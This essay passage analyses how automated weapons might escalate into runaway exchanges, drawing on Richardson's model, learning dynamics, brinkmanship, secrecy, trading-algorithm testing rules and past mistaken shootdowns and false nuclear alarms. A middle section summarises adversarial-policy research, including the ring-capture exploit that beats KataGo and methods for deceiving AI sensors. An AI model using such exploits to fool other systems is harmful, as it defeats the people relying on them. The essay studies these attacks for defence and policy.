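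If $y$ stayed fixed, $x$ would change by $k/a$ for each unit of $y$. In the same way, $y$ would change by $l/b$ for each unit of $x$. A full round of reactions therefore multiplies a disturbance by $kl/ab$, and the pair is stable only if

$$ab > kl$$

Enmity plausibly raises $k$ and $l$, because a side that expects the worst reacts more strongly to each attack. Caution lowers them, or raises $a$ and $b$. The table shows what happens when both sides start at zero with grievances of 1.

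| Reaction (*k* and *l*) | Damping (*a* and *b*) | Level at time 10 | Level at time 20 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 268 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |

The cautious and hostile pairs start out similar, with levels of about 0.9 and 1.1 at time 1. But the hostile pair's attacks keep growing, eventually doubling about every 3.5 units of time. With stronger damping, the hostile pair also settles, but at twice the cautious pair's level.

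One cautious side can also stabilize the pair, but the exchange can still be very destructive. If $k$ is 1.2 and $l$ is 0.8, their product is 0.96, just below 1. The attacks level off, but only after a long time, at 55 for the hostile side and 45 for the cautious one. Both levels are many times higher than if both sides had been cautious.

The condition for stability doesn't include $g$ or $h$, so tripling the grievances of the cautious pair would raise its eventual level from 5 to 15 without causing a runaway. Two countries that hate each other could therefore have a stable relationship if neither reacts strongly to what the other does, and two friendly ones could have an unstable relationship if their systems react strongly. In Richardson's model, enmity reduces stability only if it raises $kl$ by more than the caution it inspires raises $ab$. Supporters of both claims about adversarial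 intent tend to treat enmity as a single thing, without separating these effects.

We can't use the model to answer this question, because nobody has published reliable values of these numbers for opposing automated weapons. Its equations are also linear, so each side reacts in proportion to the other at every level. But real systems run out of ammunition, and some respond only above a set limit.

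Richardson acknowledged that his model left out deliberation, saying it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The omission is a serious problem for modelling governments, which can foresee a disaster and change course, but it matters much less for software that follows a fixed rule, at least until somebody intervenes.

The model also assumes that each side responds to an attack with more attacks, but an opponent may back down instead. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that with risk-averse players, aggression encourages aggression if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more likely to give way. Cheap, fast weapons are therefore worrying, because they could create both conditions under which hostile moves reinforce each other.

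If only one side gives way when the other escalates, one of Richardson's reaction numbers, $k$ or $l$, is negative. Their product $kl$ is then negative too, and the pair is always stable. If both sides give way strongly, the pair can still be unstable, but one side escalates while the other retreats, which isn't a flash war, though it may be a disaster for the side that retreats.

### Algorithms that learn from each other

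Richardson's numbers are fixed, but a learning system changes its behaviour based on its results. Opposed interests can make such systems less likely to settle.

Schelling used an example from Sherlock Holmes to show the difference between opposed and shared interests. Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. Moriarty has a reason to learn any pattern Holmes follows, and Holmes then has a reason to change it. If both men win a prize for meeting, they have a reason to keep choosing the first station where they meet.

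A simple calculation shows the same thing. Let one learner choose a number $x$ and another choose $y$. The first wants to make the product $xy$ as small as possible, and the second wants to make it as large as possible. At $x = y = 0$, neither can gain by changing its number alone, so this is the game's equilibrium. Now suppose that at each step both learners move a little in whichever direction would have improved their last result:

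$$x_{\text{new}} = x - sy, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + sx$$

Here $s$ is the size of the step. Squaring and adding the two new numbers gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + s^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

so the learners' distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + s^2}$ at every step. With $s$ at 0.1, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far from it as when they started. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away.

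By contrast, two learners with the shared goal of matching each other's numbers converge. If each one updates its number to reduce half the squared gap between them, the same step size shrinks the gap by 20% at every step, leaving about 1% of it after 20 steps.

The outward spiral depends partly on how the learners update. If the opposed learners took turns, they would circle without drifting steadily outward. Smaller steps also reduce the drift. With $s$ at 0.01, 1,000 steps cover roughly the same ground as 100 steps at 0.1, and the distance grows by only about 5%.

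But smaller steps don't make the learners settle. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) studied a broad family of learning rules in the limit where the steps become infinitely small. They proved that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players randomize over all their moves, the learners keep returning close to where they began and never reach the equilibrium.

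In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013) studied games between these two extremes by generating large games at random and varying the correlation between the two players' payoffs. A correlation of −1 means that whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other, and +1 means that their interests are identical. The simulated players learned by giving more weight to moves that had worked well.

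When the players forgot the past quickly, they usually settled on a single outcome. When they had longer memories, the result depended on the correlation. If it was negative, the players often never settled, and their behaviour could become chaotic, with tiny differences at the start leading to completely different results later. If it was strongly positive, they tended to settle on one of many stable outcomes. In the chaotic games, the players' total payoffs alternated between quiet periods and sudden bursts of change, which Galla and Farmer compared to those in financial markets.

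This is some of the best theoretical evidence that opposed interests make automated systems harder to predict. But it comes from abstract games that the same players repeat many times, while opposing weapons may meet only once. Many weapons also follow fixed rules and don't learn during a battle.

More importantly, learners that fail to settle don't necessarily harm each other. In the game with $x$ and $y$, one learner's loss is always the other's gain, however much their numbers swing. Likewise, Holmes and Moriarty could chase each other from station to station forever, and one of them would win the prize every time. If the two learners were weapons, their owners might find them unpredictable, but the swings could not produce a net loss for both sides.

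Learning systems can also settle on an outcome that is bad for both. Suppose two of them repeatedly play the surprise-attack game in the table, each gradually shifting towards whichever choice gives it the better result. If both start with an 11% chance of attacking, they learn to attack every time, but if both start at 9%, they learn to wait. The two outcomes are equally stable. The greatest risk of mutual harm is therefore in mixed-motive games, where the systems share an interest but may learn to act against it.

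### When governments want some risk

The discussion so far assumes that governments want to prevent runaways. But a government may want a crisis to be a little unstable, because the danger puts pressure on its opponent. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the basis of brinkmanship.

A threat to start an all-out war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would also ruin whoever made it. A threat to create a risk of war is more believable. If someone in a rowing boat says he will tip it over unless his companion rows, she probably won't believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, she has a reason to row. The threat works because he doesn't fully control whether the boat tips over.

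Schelling took the idea to an extreme with an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner sets it going and shows the enemy that nobody can switch it off until the enemy gives in. Each day the wheel spins, with a known chance of starting a total war. Schelling thought that smaller military actions, such as a limited war, worked partly this way, because each made a larger war somewhat more likely. Wilson compares such a threat to a shock to a stable system. The side making the threat counts on the system to recover most of the time.

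Competing for an advantage can produce the same danger without anybody planning it. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes how a government may send soldiers into disputed territory so that its opponent must either accept their presence or fight. Britain and France both did this in the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed after local commanders made decisions that nobody had foreseen, and neither side could back down. Something similar happened before the 1962 war between China and India.

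They also quote Schelling's example of a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter. Each can win by being the first to make a final offer. But if a letter binds its writer once signed, both may sign before either letter arrives, making a sale impossible. Automated systems could recreate this problem. Each government might set its system to respond automatically, hoping to make the other back down, without yet knowing that the other had done the same.

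Still, automation seems poorly suited to deliberate brinkmanship, because the enemy needs time to give in. Schelling himself wrote that the enemy must be able to comply quickly enough to keep the total risk tolerable. Suppose that the black box has a 1% chance of starting a war each day and the enemy needs a week to comply. The chance of war in that time is

$$1 - 0.99^7 \approx 6.8\%$$

If the wheel instead spins once a second and the enemy needs ten minutes, there are 600 spins and the chance of war is about 99.8%. War would then almost certainly start before the threat could achieve anything. A government that wanted to create some risk would do better to move its ships closer or raise its alert level, while keeping its fastest systems as stable as possible.

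Schelling opposed hair-trigger nuclear forces, calling in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". There is no public evidence that any government has deliberately made an automated weapon unstable to frighten an opponent. But Schelling's argument gives governments a reason to resist some safeguards. A country that relies on the fear of escalation to deter a stronger enemy may not want to prove that escalation is impossible. Trading firms rarely have a comparable reason to preserve the risk of a crash, since they don't usually bargain by threatening to bring down the whole market.

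## Whether secrecy slows escalation or feeds it

A government that hides how its automated weapons behave makes them harder to manipulate but easier to set off by accident. These two effects are hard to separate, because an opponent that knows enough to avoid setting off a system may also know enough to set it off on purpose.

### Beating a system that stays the same

An attacker who can practise against a fixed system may learn to beat it without becoming good at the task. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. The team kept fixed a runner that other researchers had trained, and trained a new blocker only to beat it. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. The runner lost 86% of its games against it, compared with 47% against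 a normal blocker. Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so the runner was not losing merely because its opponent looked unfamiliar.

The new blocker needed less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had, and it learned from the runner's moves without access to the runner's code. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers normally test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further learning can't introduce new faults. This is sensible, but it also lets an enemy train against a system that doesn't change.

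*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach used against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could query a copy of KataGo to see how it would play in any position, but could not inspect its neural network. It learned to win 97% of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it.

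Searching more before each move gave KataGo only limited protection. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo's search would have taken over an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions from the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The training protected KataGo from the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games. They then put another copy through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat nearly every attacker it had met, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of games. Using a different type of neural network didn't help either. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a retrained defence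 also collapsed in other simulated contests once the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

### How much secrecy protects

Tseng and colleagues' attackers had practised against the systems they beat. Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had practised against. Denying an attacker access to a system can therefore greatly reduce its chance of winning.

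But people could use the same idea against other programs. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring trick by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games, without a computer's help, against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else was running online. Other players have since used the trick against several other programs. An enemy might similarly find a weakness in a weapon system it can buy or copy, then try it on a secret one.

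Other research gives mixed evidence on how well attacks transfer between systems. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of one attack against six defended systems and found little overlap between the versions that worked best against each. An attacker would therefore have to tune its method to each defence, which is difficult if it can't test the defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attack that carried over between programs for poker and other games, but that attacker could take away some of its victim's options, which is more like jamming a weapon than deceiving it.

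Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, warned armed forces that an attacker can fool an image-recognition system without seeing how it works, and can learn about its structure by testing it repeatedly. He added that weapons often share code, so a method of seizing one drone may work on all of them. Secrecy is therefore most valuable for a system that rarely operates where an enemy can watch it and shares little with systems the enemy already owns. An Aegis ship with its automatic rules switched off fits this description better than a cheap drone that the enemy can capture in large numbers.

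Secrecy about a military system mostly protects its owner from losing, since most enemies would rather defeat the system than provoke it. Secrecy slows escalation only when someone wants to provoke the system, such as a third party hoping to start a war between its enemies.

### Guessing the other half of the loop

Secrecy also forces each side to guess the other's response rate, which is one of the two factors multiplied to give the loop gain. Suppose an engineer believes the enemy's system answers each attack with an average of 1.1 attacks, and sets her own system to answer with 0.8. She expects a loop gain of 0.88. If the enemy's real figure is 1.4, the gain is 1.12 and any exchange will grow.

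She could plan for the highest figure the enemy might have. If that is 2, her system must answer each attack with less than 0.5. If the enemy had disclosed its actual figure of 1.4, anything below about 0.71 would have been enough. So two secretive sides can still be stable, but each must show more restraint than if it knew the other's rule. But when armed forces plan for the worst, they usually worry about failing to answer an attack, which pushes them towards a stronger response.

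### What a trading firm must test

Trading firms hide their rules too, but European law requires them to test their algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) sets out firms' duties under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets. Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or add to disorder in the market. The algorithm must also keep working under stress, and the firm must be able to switch it off. A person chosen by senior management must approve its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many securities and markets it trades.

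The firm must run these tests outside its live trading system but may use its own test environment. Another test checks that the algorithm communicates properly with the trading venue. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, includes a version of the rules in its handbook and explains there that this communication test covers only the most basic elements.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also places duties on trading venues. The British version, *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, requires a venue's members to certify that they have tested each algorithm against disorderly trading and to explain how they tested it. Venues must give members somewhere to test, such as a simulator that reproduces real market conditions, including disorderly ones, as closely as possible.

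None of these rules requires a firm to show its code to a rival. The tests show how one program reacts to a sudden fall, which is only one part of the loop. That can still be useful, because if each of two systems reliably responds to a disturbance with a smaller one, their loop gain is below 1, even if neither owner knows anything else about the other's system.

This guarantee fails when many programs react to the same price. Suppose a program passes its test because it responds to the sale of 100 shares by selling only 20. Ten such programs in the same market would respond to that sale by selling 200 shares, then respond to those 200 by selling 400, and so on. This problem would be easier for two opposing forces, as long as each tested all its weapons together.

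It is unclear how well the European tests work. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), acknowledged in February that national supervisors had handled testing differently. Its guidance calls for new tests after any change that might alter an algorithm's behaviour, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

The rules have not ended flash crashes. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest, and Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%. The algorithm followed the trader's instructions, so stricter limits on orders would probably have helped more than better tests.

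### Why opponents can't copy the tests

A trading venue can build a good simulator because it writes the trading rules, but nobody writes such rules for a battle. Altmann and Sauer doubt that opposing forces could test their systems together, and Eckersley calls the interactions between opposing nations' systems "impossible to model". That is probably right about the exact course of an exchange of fire, but it may be too pessimistic about simpler quantities, such as the most a system will fire in response.

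Another obstacle, suggested by research on Go, is that a joint test could teach an enemy how to beat a system even if the enemy never saw its code. To test the interaction properly, each side would need to run its system against a copy of the other's, which is the kind of access that Wang and colleagues' attacker needed.

The two sides could limit this risk by asking a neutral laboratory to run only a few dozen tests and report only whether exchanges grew or died out. The attackers in the research needed far more practice than a few dozen tests would provide. A human expert might still learn something useful from the records of even a few tests, so the laboratory would have to keep the records secret. No rival powers are known to have tried this.

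### When doubt deters and when it alarms

Secrecy about which weapons a country has can also sometimes prevent an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. A dove would not attack even an unarmed country, a hawk would attack even an armed one, and an opportunist would attack a country it knew was unarmed but not one it knew was armed.

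Suppose that attacking an armed country would cost an opportunist 60, while leaving that country alone would cost it 10. The weapons make attacking less attractive by 50. If the small power refuses inspections and has a 40% chance of being armed, an attack pays only if the opportunist would gain more than

$$0.4 \times 50 = 20$$

An opportunist that doesn't know whether a country is armed stays away if it would gain only 10 from attacking, though it would have attacked had it known the country was unarmed. If it would gain 35, it attacks, though it would have stayed away had it known the country was armed. Uncertainty therefore deters opponents with little to gain but leads those with more to gain to attack countries that turn out to be armed.

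Inspections can also give an unarmed country a strong reason to arm, if they would reveal its weakness to opportunists. Baliga and Sjöström found that doubt about whether a small power is armed can partly replace weapons, but whether this helps the big power depends on how much weapons cost the small one. If they are very expensive, the small power won't arm even under inspection, so the big power gains nothing from doubt. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and doubt mostly causes mistakes. At prices in between, doubt can prevent so much arming that even opportunists prefer it to inspections. The small power may still be worse off, because it suffers the mistaken attacks.

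An armed country may also have reason to keep quiet about its weapons. In the model, a few small powers might share their weapons with terrorists, and a country that reveals its weapons could look like one of those powers. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two enemies, one likely to attack if the country looks weak and the other if the country seems to be growing strong. Such a country may prefer to leave both enemies in doubt, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

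Saddam Hussein's Iraq shows why a state might leave its enemies in doubt about its weapons, and why doing so is dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that Saddam refused to remove all suspicion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Iraq no longer had such weapons, but the suspicion that it did was part of the reason the United States invaded in 2003.

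The model deals with deliberate choices by governments and with which weapons a country has, so it gives much less support to hiding how those weapons react. A secret arsenal can deter because the enemy knows it might exist, but a secret firing rule deters only an enemy that suspects there is a line it shouldn't cross. An enemy that suspects nothing may cross that line by accident.

### Alerts that set each other off

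Governments often see what the other side is doing without knowing the rule or plan behind it. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken described how this could make a nuclear crisis worse. The United States and the Soviet Union each monitored the other's forces with sensors and was ready to raise its own alert level if the sensors detected threatening activity. Bracken argued that this connected their forces into something like a single system. If one side put its bombers on alert as a precaution, the other would notice and take precautions too, which would alarm the side that had moved first. He compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's preparations gave the others a reason to hurry.

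A precaution is alarming when it looks like preparation for an attack. Suppose a government planning an attack would raise its alert level 90% of the time, and a government with no such plan would do so 10% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 5% chance of attack would raise that estimate to about 32% on seeing the alert. That is above the 10% threshold beyond which striking first was the better choice in the surprise-attack game from the previous section.

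Now suppose the government had announced that it always raises its alert level when its opponent does, and its opponent has just done so. The government would go on alert whether or not it planned to attack, so the alert is no longer evidence of an attack and the observer's estimate stays at 5%. Publishing the rule makes the same alert much less frightening. But a government that did plan to attack could provoke its opponent into going on alert, then use its own alert to hide its preparations. Disclosure is therefore safest for precautions that do little to help an attack.

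### When the sensors are wrong

An enemy that can control what a system's sensors detect doesn't need to know the system's rules. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, argues that deceiving the sensors is a greater worry than directly attacking the program that makes decisions. A person watching that program may notice when it does something absurd, such as treating a turtle as a rifle. The tricks that fool image-recognition software rarely fool people, so Danks recommends that people supervise AI systems wherever possible.

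Armed forces collect far more surveillance data than people can examine, so AI systems sort much of it before anyone sees the results. An enemy that deceives those systems distorts the information people use to make decisions. Danks uses nuclear weapons as an extreme example. A human may have sole authority to launch them but still rely on a false report that no human has checked.

Danks sees several limits to human checking. Commanders could insist on AI systems that explain their conclusions, but they would have fewer systems to choose from, and those systems might be less accurate. Some sensors process data themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to see it. Even if it does, there may be no time to look at it.

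The case for secrecy is weaker because weapons often operate in places the enemy controls. There, the enemy can arrange what the sensors see and learn from how the weapons react, even if it knows nothing about their code. But a false report causes runaway escalation only if the loop gain is already above 1, or if the report convinces people that they are facing a major attack and should respond more strongly.

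Gleave and colleagues tried a blunter defence against deception by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the blocker that lay on the ground, but it lost to a normal blocker 78% of the time, up from 47%. A weapon that ignored the enemy would be hard to deceive and could not take part in a feedback loop, but it would be of little use.

### Code, firing thresholds and intentions

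The code of a military system is the most important thing to keep secret, because a rival that had it could practise against it without limit. The rival doesn't need the code to avoid an accident. Trading firms can test their programs without seeing each other's, and armed forces could in principle agree on limits to their systems' behaviour without revealing how those systems work.

Firing thresholds are a harder case. An enemy that knows exactly what will make a ship fire can stay just short of it, or send decoys that just cross it. Publishing only a rough threshold gives away less. In May 2020, the US Navy warned vessels in the Gulf region that it might treat an armed vessel within 100 metres of its ships as a threat. A hostile captain who reads the warning learns that he can probably approach to 110 metres, but others learn to keep their distance, and nobody learns precisely what would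 draw fire.

Governments could also disclose the limits on their systems' automatic responses. If each side promised that its system would respond to an attack with one at most 0.9 times as large, both would know that the loop gain could not exceed 0.81. An adversary would find it hard to use such a promise to start a runaway, but the promise might encourage small attacks by making the automatic response predictable. A government could reduce this problem by leaving people free to order a larger response. The promise would also be easier to believe if the limit came from hardware, since short-range interceptors can't reach distant airfields however they are programmed.

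A government can easily declare peaceful intentions, but it is hard to prove them because, as Fearon argued, governments have reasons to misrepresent their intentions. Revealing peaceful intentions can also be risky if an opportunist takes them for weakness. But hiding intentions can be dangerous too, as in the arms race that Baliga and Sjöström modelled earlier.

An experiment could test how much disclosure is safe. Some teams would build automated defences, and others would try to provoke them into runaway exchanges. Some attackers would know nothing about the defences, some would know the published limits, and some would have all the code. Researchers would count the runaways that attackers caused on purpose and, in separate trials, those that began with random false alarms. If published limits prevented more accidental runaways than they allowed attackers to cause, secrecy about those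 limits would do more harm than good. The researchers should vary how much practice the attackers get, because unlimited practice would make secrecy look less useful than it would be against an enemy with only a few chances to learn.

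## Whether military caution holds under pressure

Conservative defaults prevent accidents only if crews keep to them when they believe an attack is coming. The record is mixed. Armed forces have often tightened their rules after shooting down the wrong aircraft, and people have usually stopped a misbehaving weapon after a shot or two. But crews under threat have also fired on weak evidence, and since January 2026 American policy has openly put speed first.

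### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

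When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it cautiously told crews not to use automatic mode. It dropped that default in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced a new threat. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for an operator to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft's identification device, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had probably lost power without warning the crew.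 The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification check, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired on the Tornado, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A person approved the shot after the computer misidentified the aircraft, but this human check added little protection because the Army had taught crews to trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". The Army also acknowledged, in a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened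 operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 one day (according to Scharre) or two days (according to SpaceNews) after the loss of the Tornado. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that destroyed its radar, but nobody died. Robert Riggs, a reporter who was with the battery, recalled in The Register (2004) that everyone there thought the Iraqis were attacking with mortars.

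Of these incidents, this one is closest to a flash war, because one system's automatic tracking provoked an attack from the other side, and neither side knew whom it was facing. But a human pilot decided to fire, and the battery did not fire back, so the exchange went no further.

After losing the Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found an American F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

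The standby rule was the kind of safeguard that the case for military caution relies on. It failed because one action both prepared the weapon and released it. The key on an Aegis ship could have the same weakness if the person turning it was mistaken about the system's mode.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason to fire at any airplane. But the computer had classified both planes as missiles, so an order not to shoot at aircraft would not have saved either one.

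The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. Hawley points out that this practically took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile would often arrive before approval did. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot was defending.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

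American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the two errors with the 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, which works out to one error for every 20,500 flights. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the area had millions of chances to make such a mistake.

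An Army officer used the same kind of comparison to defend Patriot in Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*. With more than 15,800 flights by mid-April, he said, about 99.8% had gone unharmed by Patriot. (Two losses in 15,800 flights actually makes it nearer 99.99%.)

Both rates are correct, and they differ so much because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. To get the share of mistaken engagements down to 1%, Patriot could have made only about one mistake in 450,000 flights:

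$$\frac{41{,}000/450{,}000}{9 + 41{,}000/450{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of Patriot's engagements. The actual share, 18%, therefore reflects how few missiles Iraq fired as well as how Patriot performed.

Eleven engagements are also too few to measure Patriot's reliability precisely. If the engagements were independent, two accidents in 11 would give a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 2% to 52%. Even 11 correct engagements would have been compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%. A weapon that has had no accidents may therefore still be quite dangerous if it has fired only a few times.

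More revealingly, the Army had warnings. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had described the dangers of relying on automatic mode. But the Army never included what it knew about misclassified targets in its crew training. An organisation that feared its own weapons should have acted on these warnings.

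After the accidents, the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer. But a decade later, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The Defense Science Board had recommended more human control, which is probably right, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had control but no good reason to doubt the computer.

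### Other mistaken shootdowns

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship sent several radio warnings, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Crew members had told him that the airliner was descending towards them, but the Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing.

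An Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the airliner seemed to be approaching the city. They said the operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the permission he needed. A Canadian team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but called Iran's account incomplete. If that account is right, the procedure was cautious but the operator didn't follow it.

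In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The ships in its group had earlier defended themselves against drones and missiles from Yemen. Both aviators ejected safely. The Navy's investigation found that the cruiser had mistaken returning aircraft for anti-ship missiles.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in early March 2026, during the war with Iran. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks, according to Večernji list's *Tri američka aviona F-15 oborila kuvajtska protuzračna obrana*. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and all six crew members ejected safely, NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reported. The Chinese report *在伊朗被击落的美军飞行员，被曝此前也在科威特遭友军误击* (熊, 2026) attributes the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. That would make the incident a pilot's mistake, but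 neither government seems to have confirmed this account.

For five of these incidents, there is enough evidence to separate what the machines did from what people did.

| Incident | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Correctly showed the aircraft climbing | Reported it as descending, then fired |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified it as a missile | Approved the shot |
| F-16 and Patriot, 2003 | Locked on to a friendly aircraft | Fired at the Patriot radar |
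| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a false missile, then fired by itself | Made launchers ready without meaning to fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Showed a false heading | Misaligned the radar, then fired without permission |

A person decided to fire in every case except the F/A-18 in 2003. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds when that human expects an attack. Still, Scharre credits Patriot's operators with preventing many more losses by halting the system once it was clearly malfunctioning. A fully autonomous battery could have made the Tornado mistake repeatedly.

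None of these accidents set off a runaway exchange. Most of the victims were friendly forces or civilians, so there was no opposing machine to fire back. Iran could have retaliated for flight 655, but it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month, for several reasons. These cases show how easily a mistaken first shot can happen, but they provide little evidence about loop gain.

### False nuclear alarms

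On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. By then, fighters and, without the president aboard, his emergency command aircraft had taken off.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of a missile attack, and the number of missiles on the screens kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault caused a second false alarm three days later.

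In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely report five missile launches. Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning partly because a real American first strike would have involved far more missiles. Relations were tense, and some Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise would disguise an attack.

These cases support the argument for military caution better than the Patriot ones do. The computers raised the alarms but could not launch anything, and people had other evidence to check. But the precautions were risky, because if Soviet commanders had seen American bombers preparing to take off, they might have raised their own alert level, as Bracken feared.

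### Good design or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan asked whether good design explained the absence of accidental nuclear war. He compared Perrow's theory of normal accidents with high-reliability theory, which researchers developed by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous work that rarely goes badly wrong. According to high-reliability theory, an organisation can be extremely safe if its leaders put safety first, it has backups for people and equipment, it trains constantly and it learns from mistakes.

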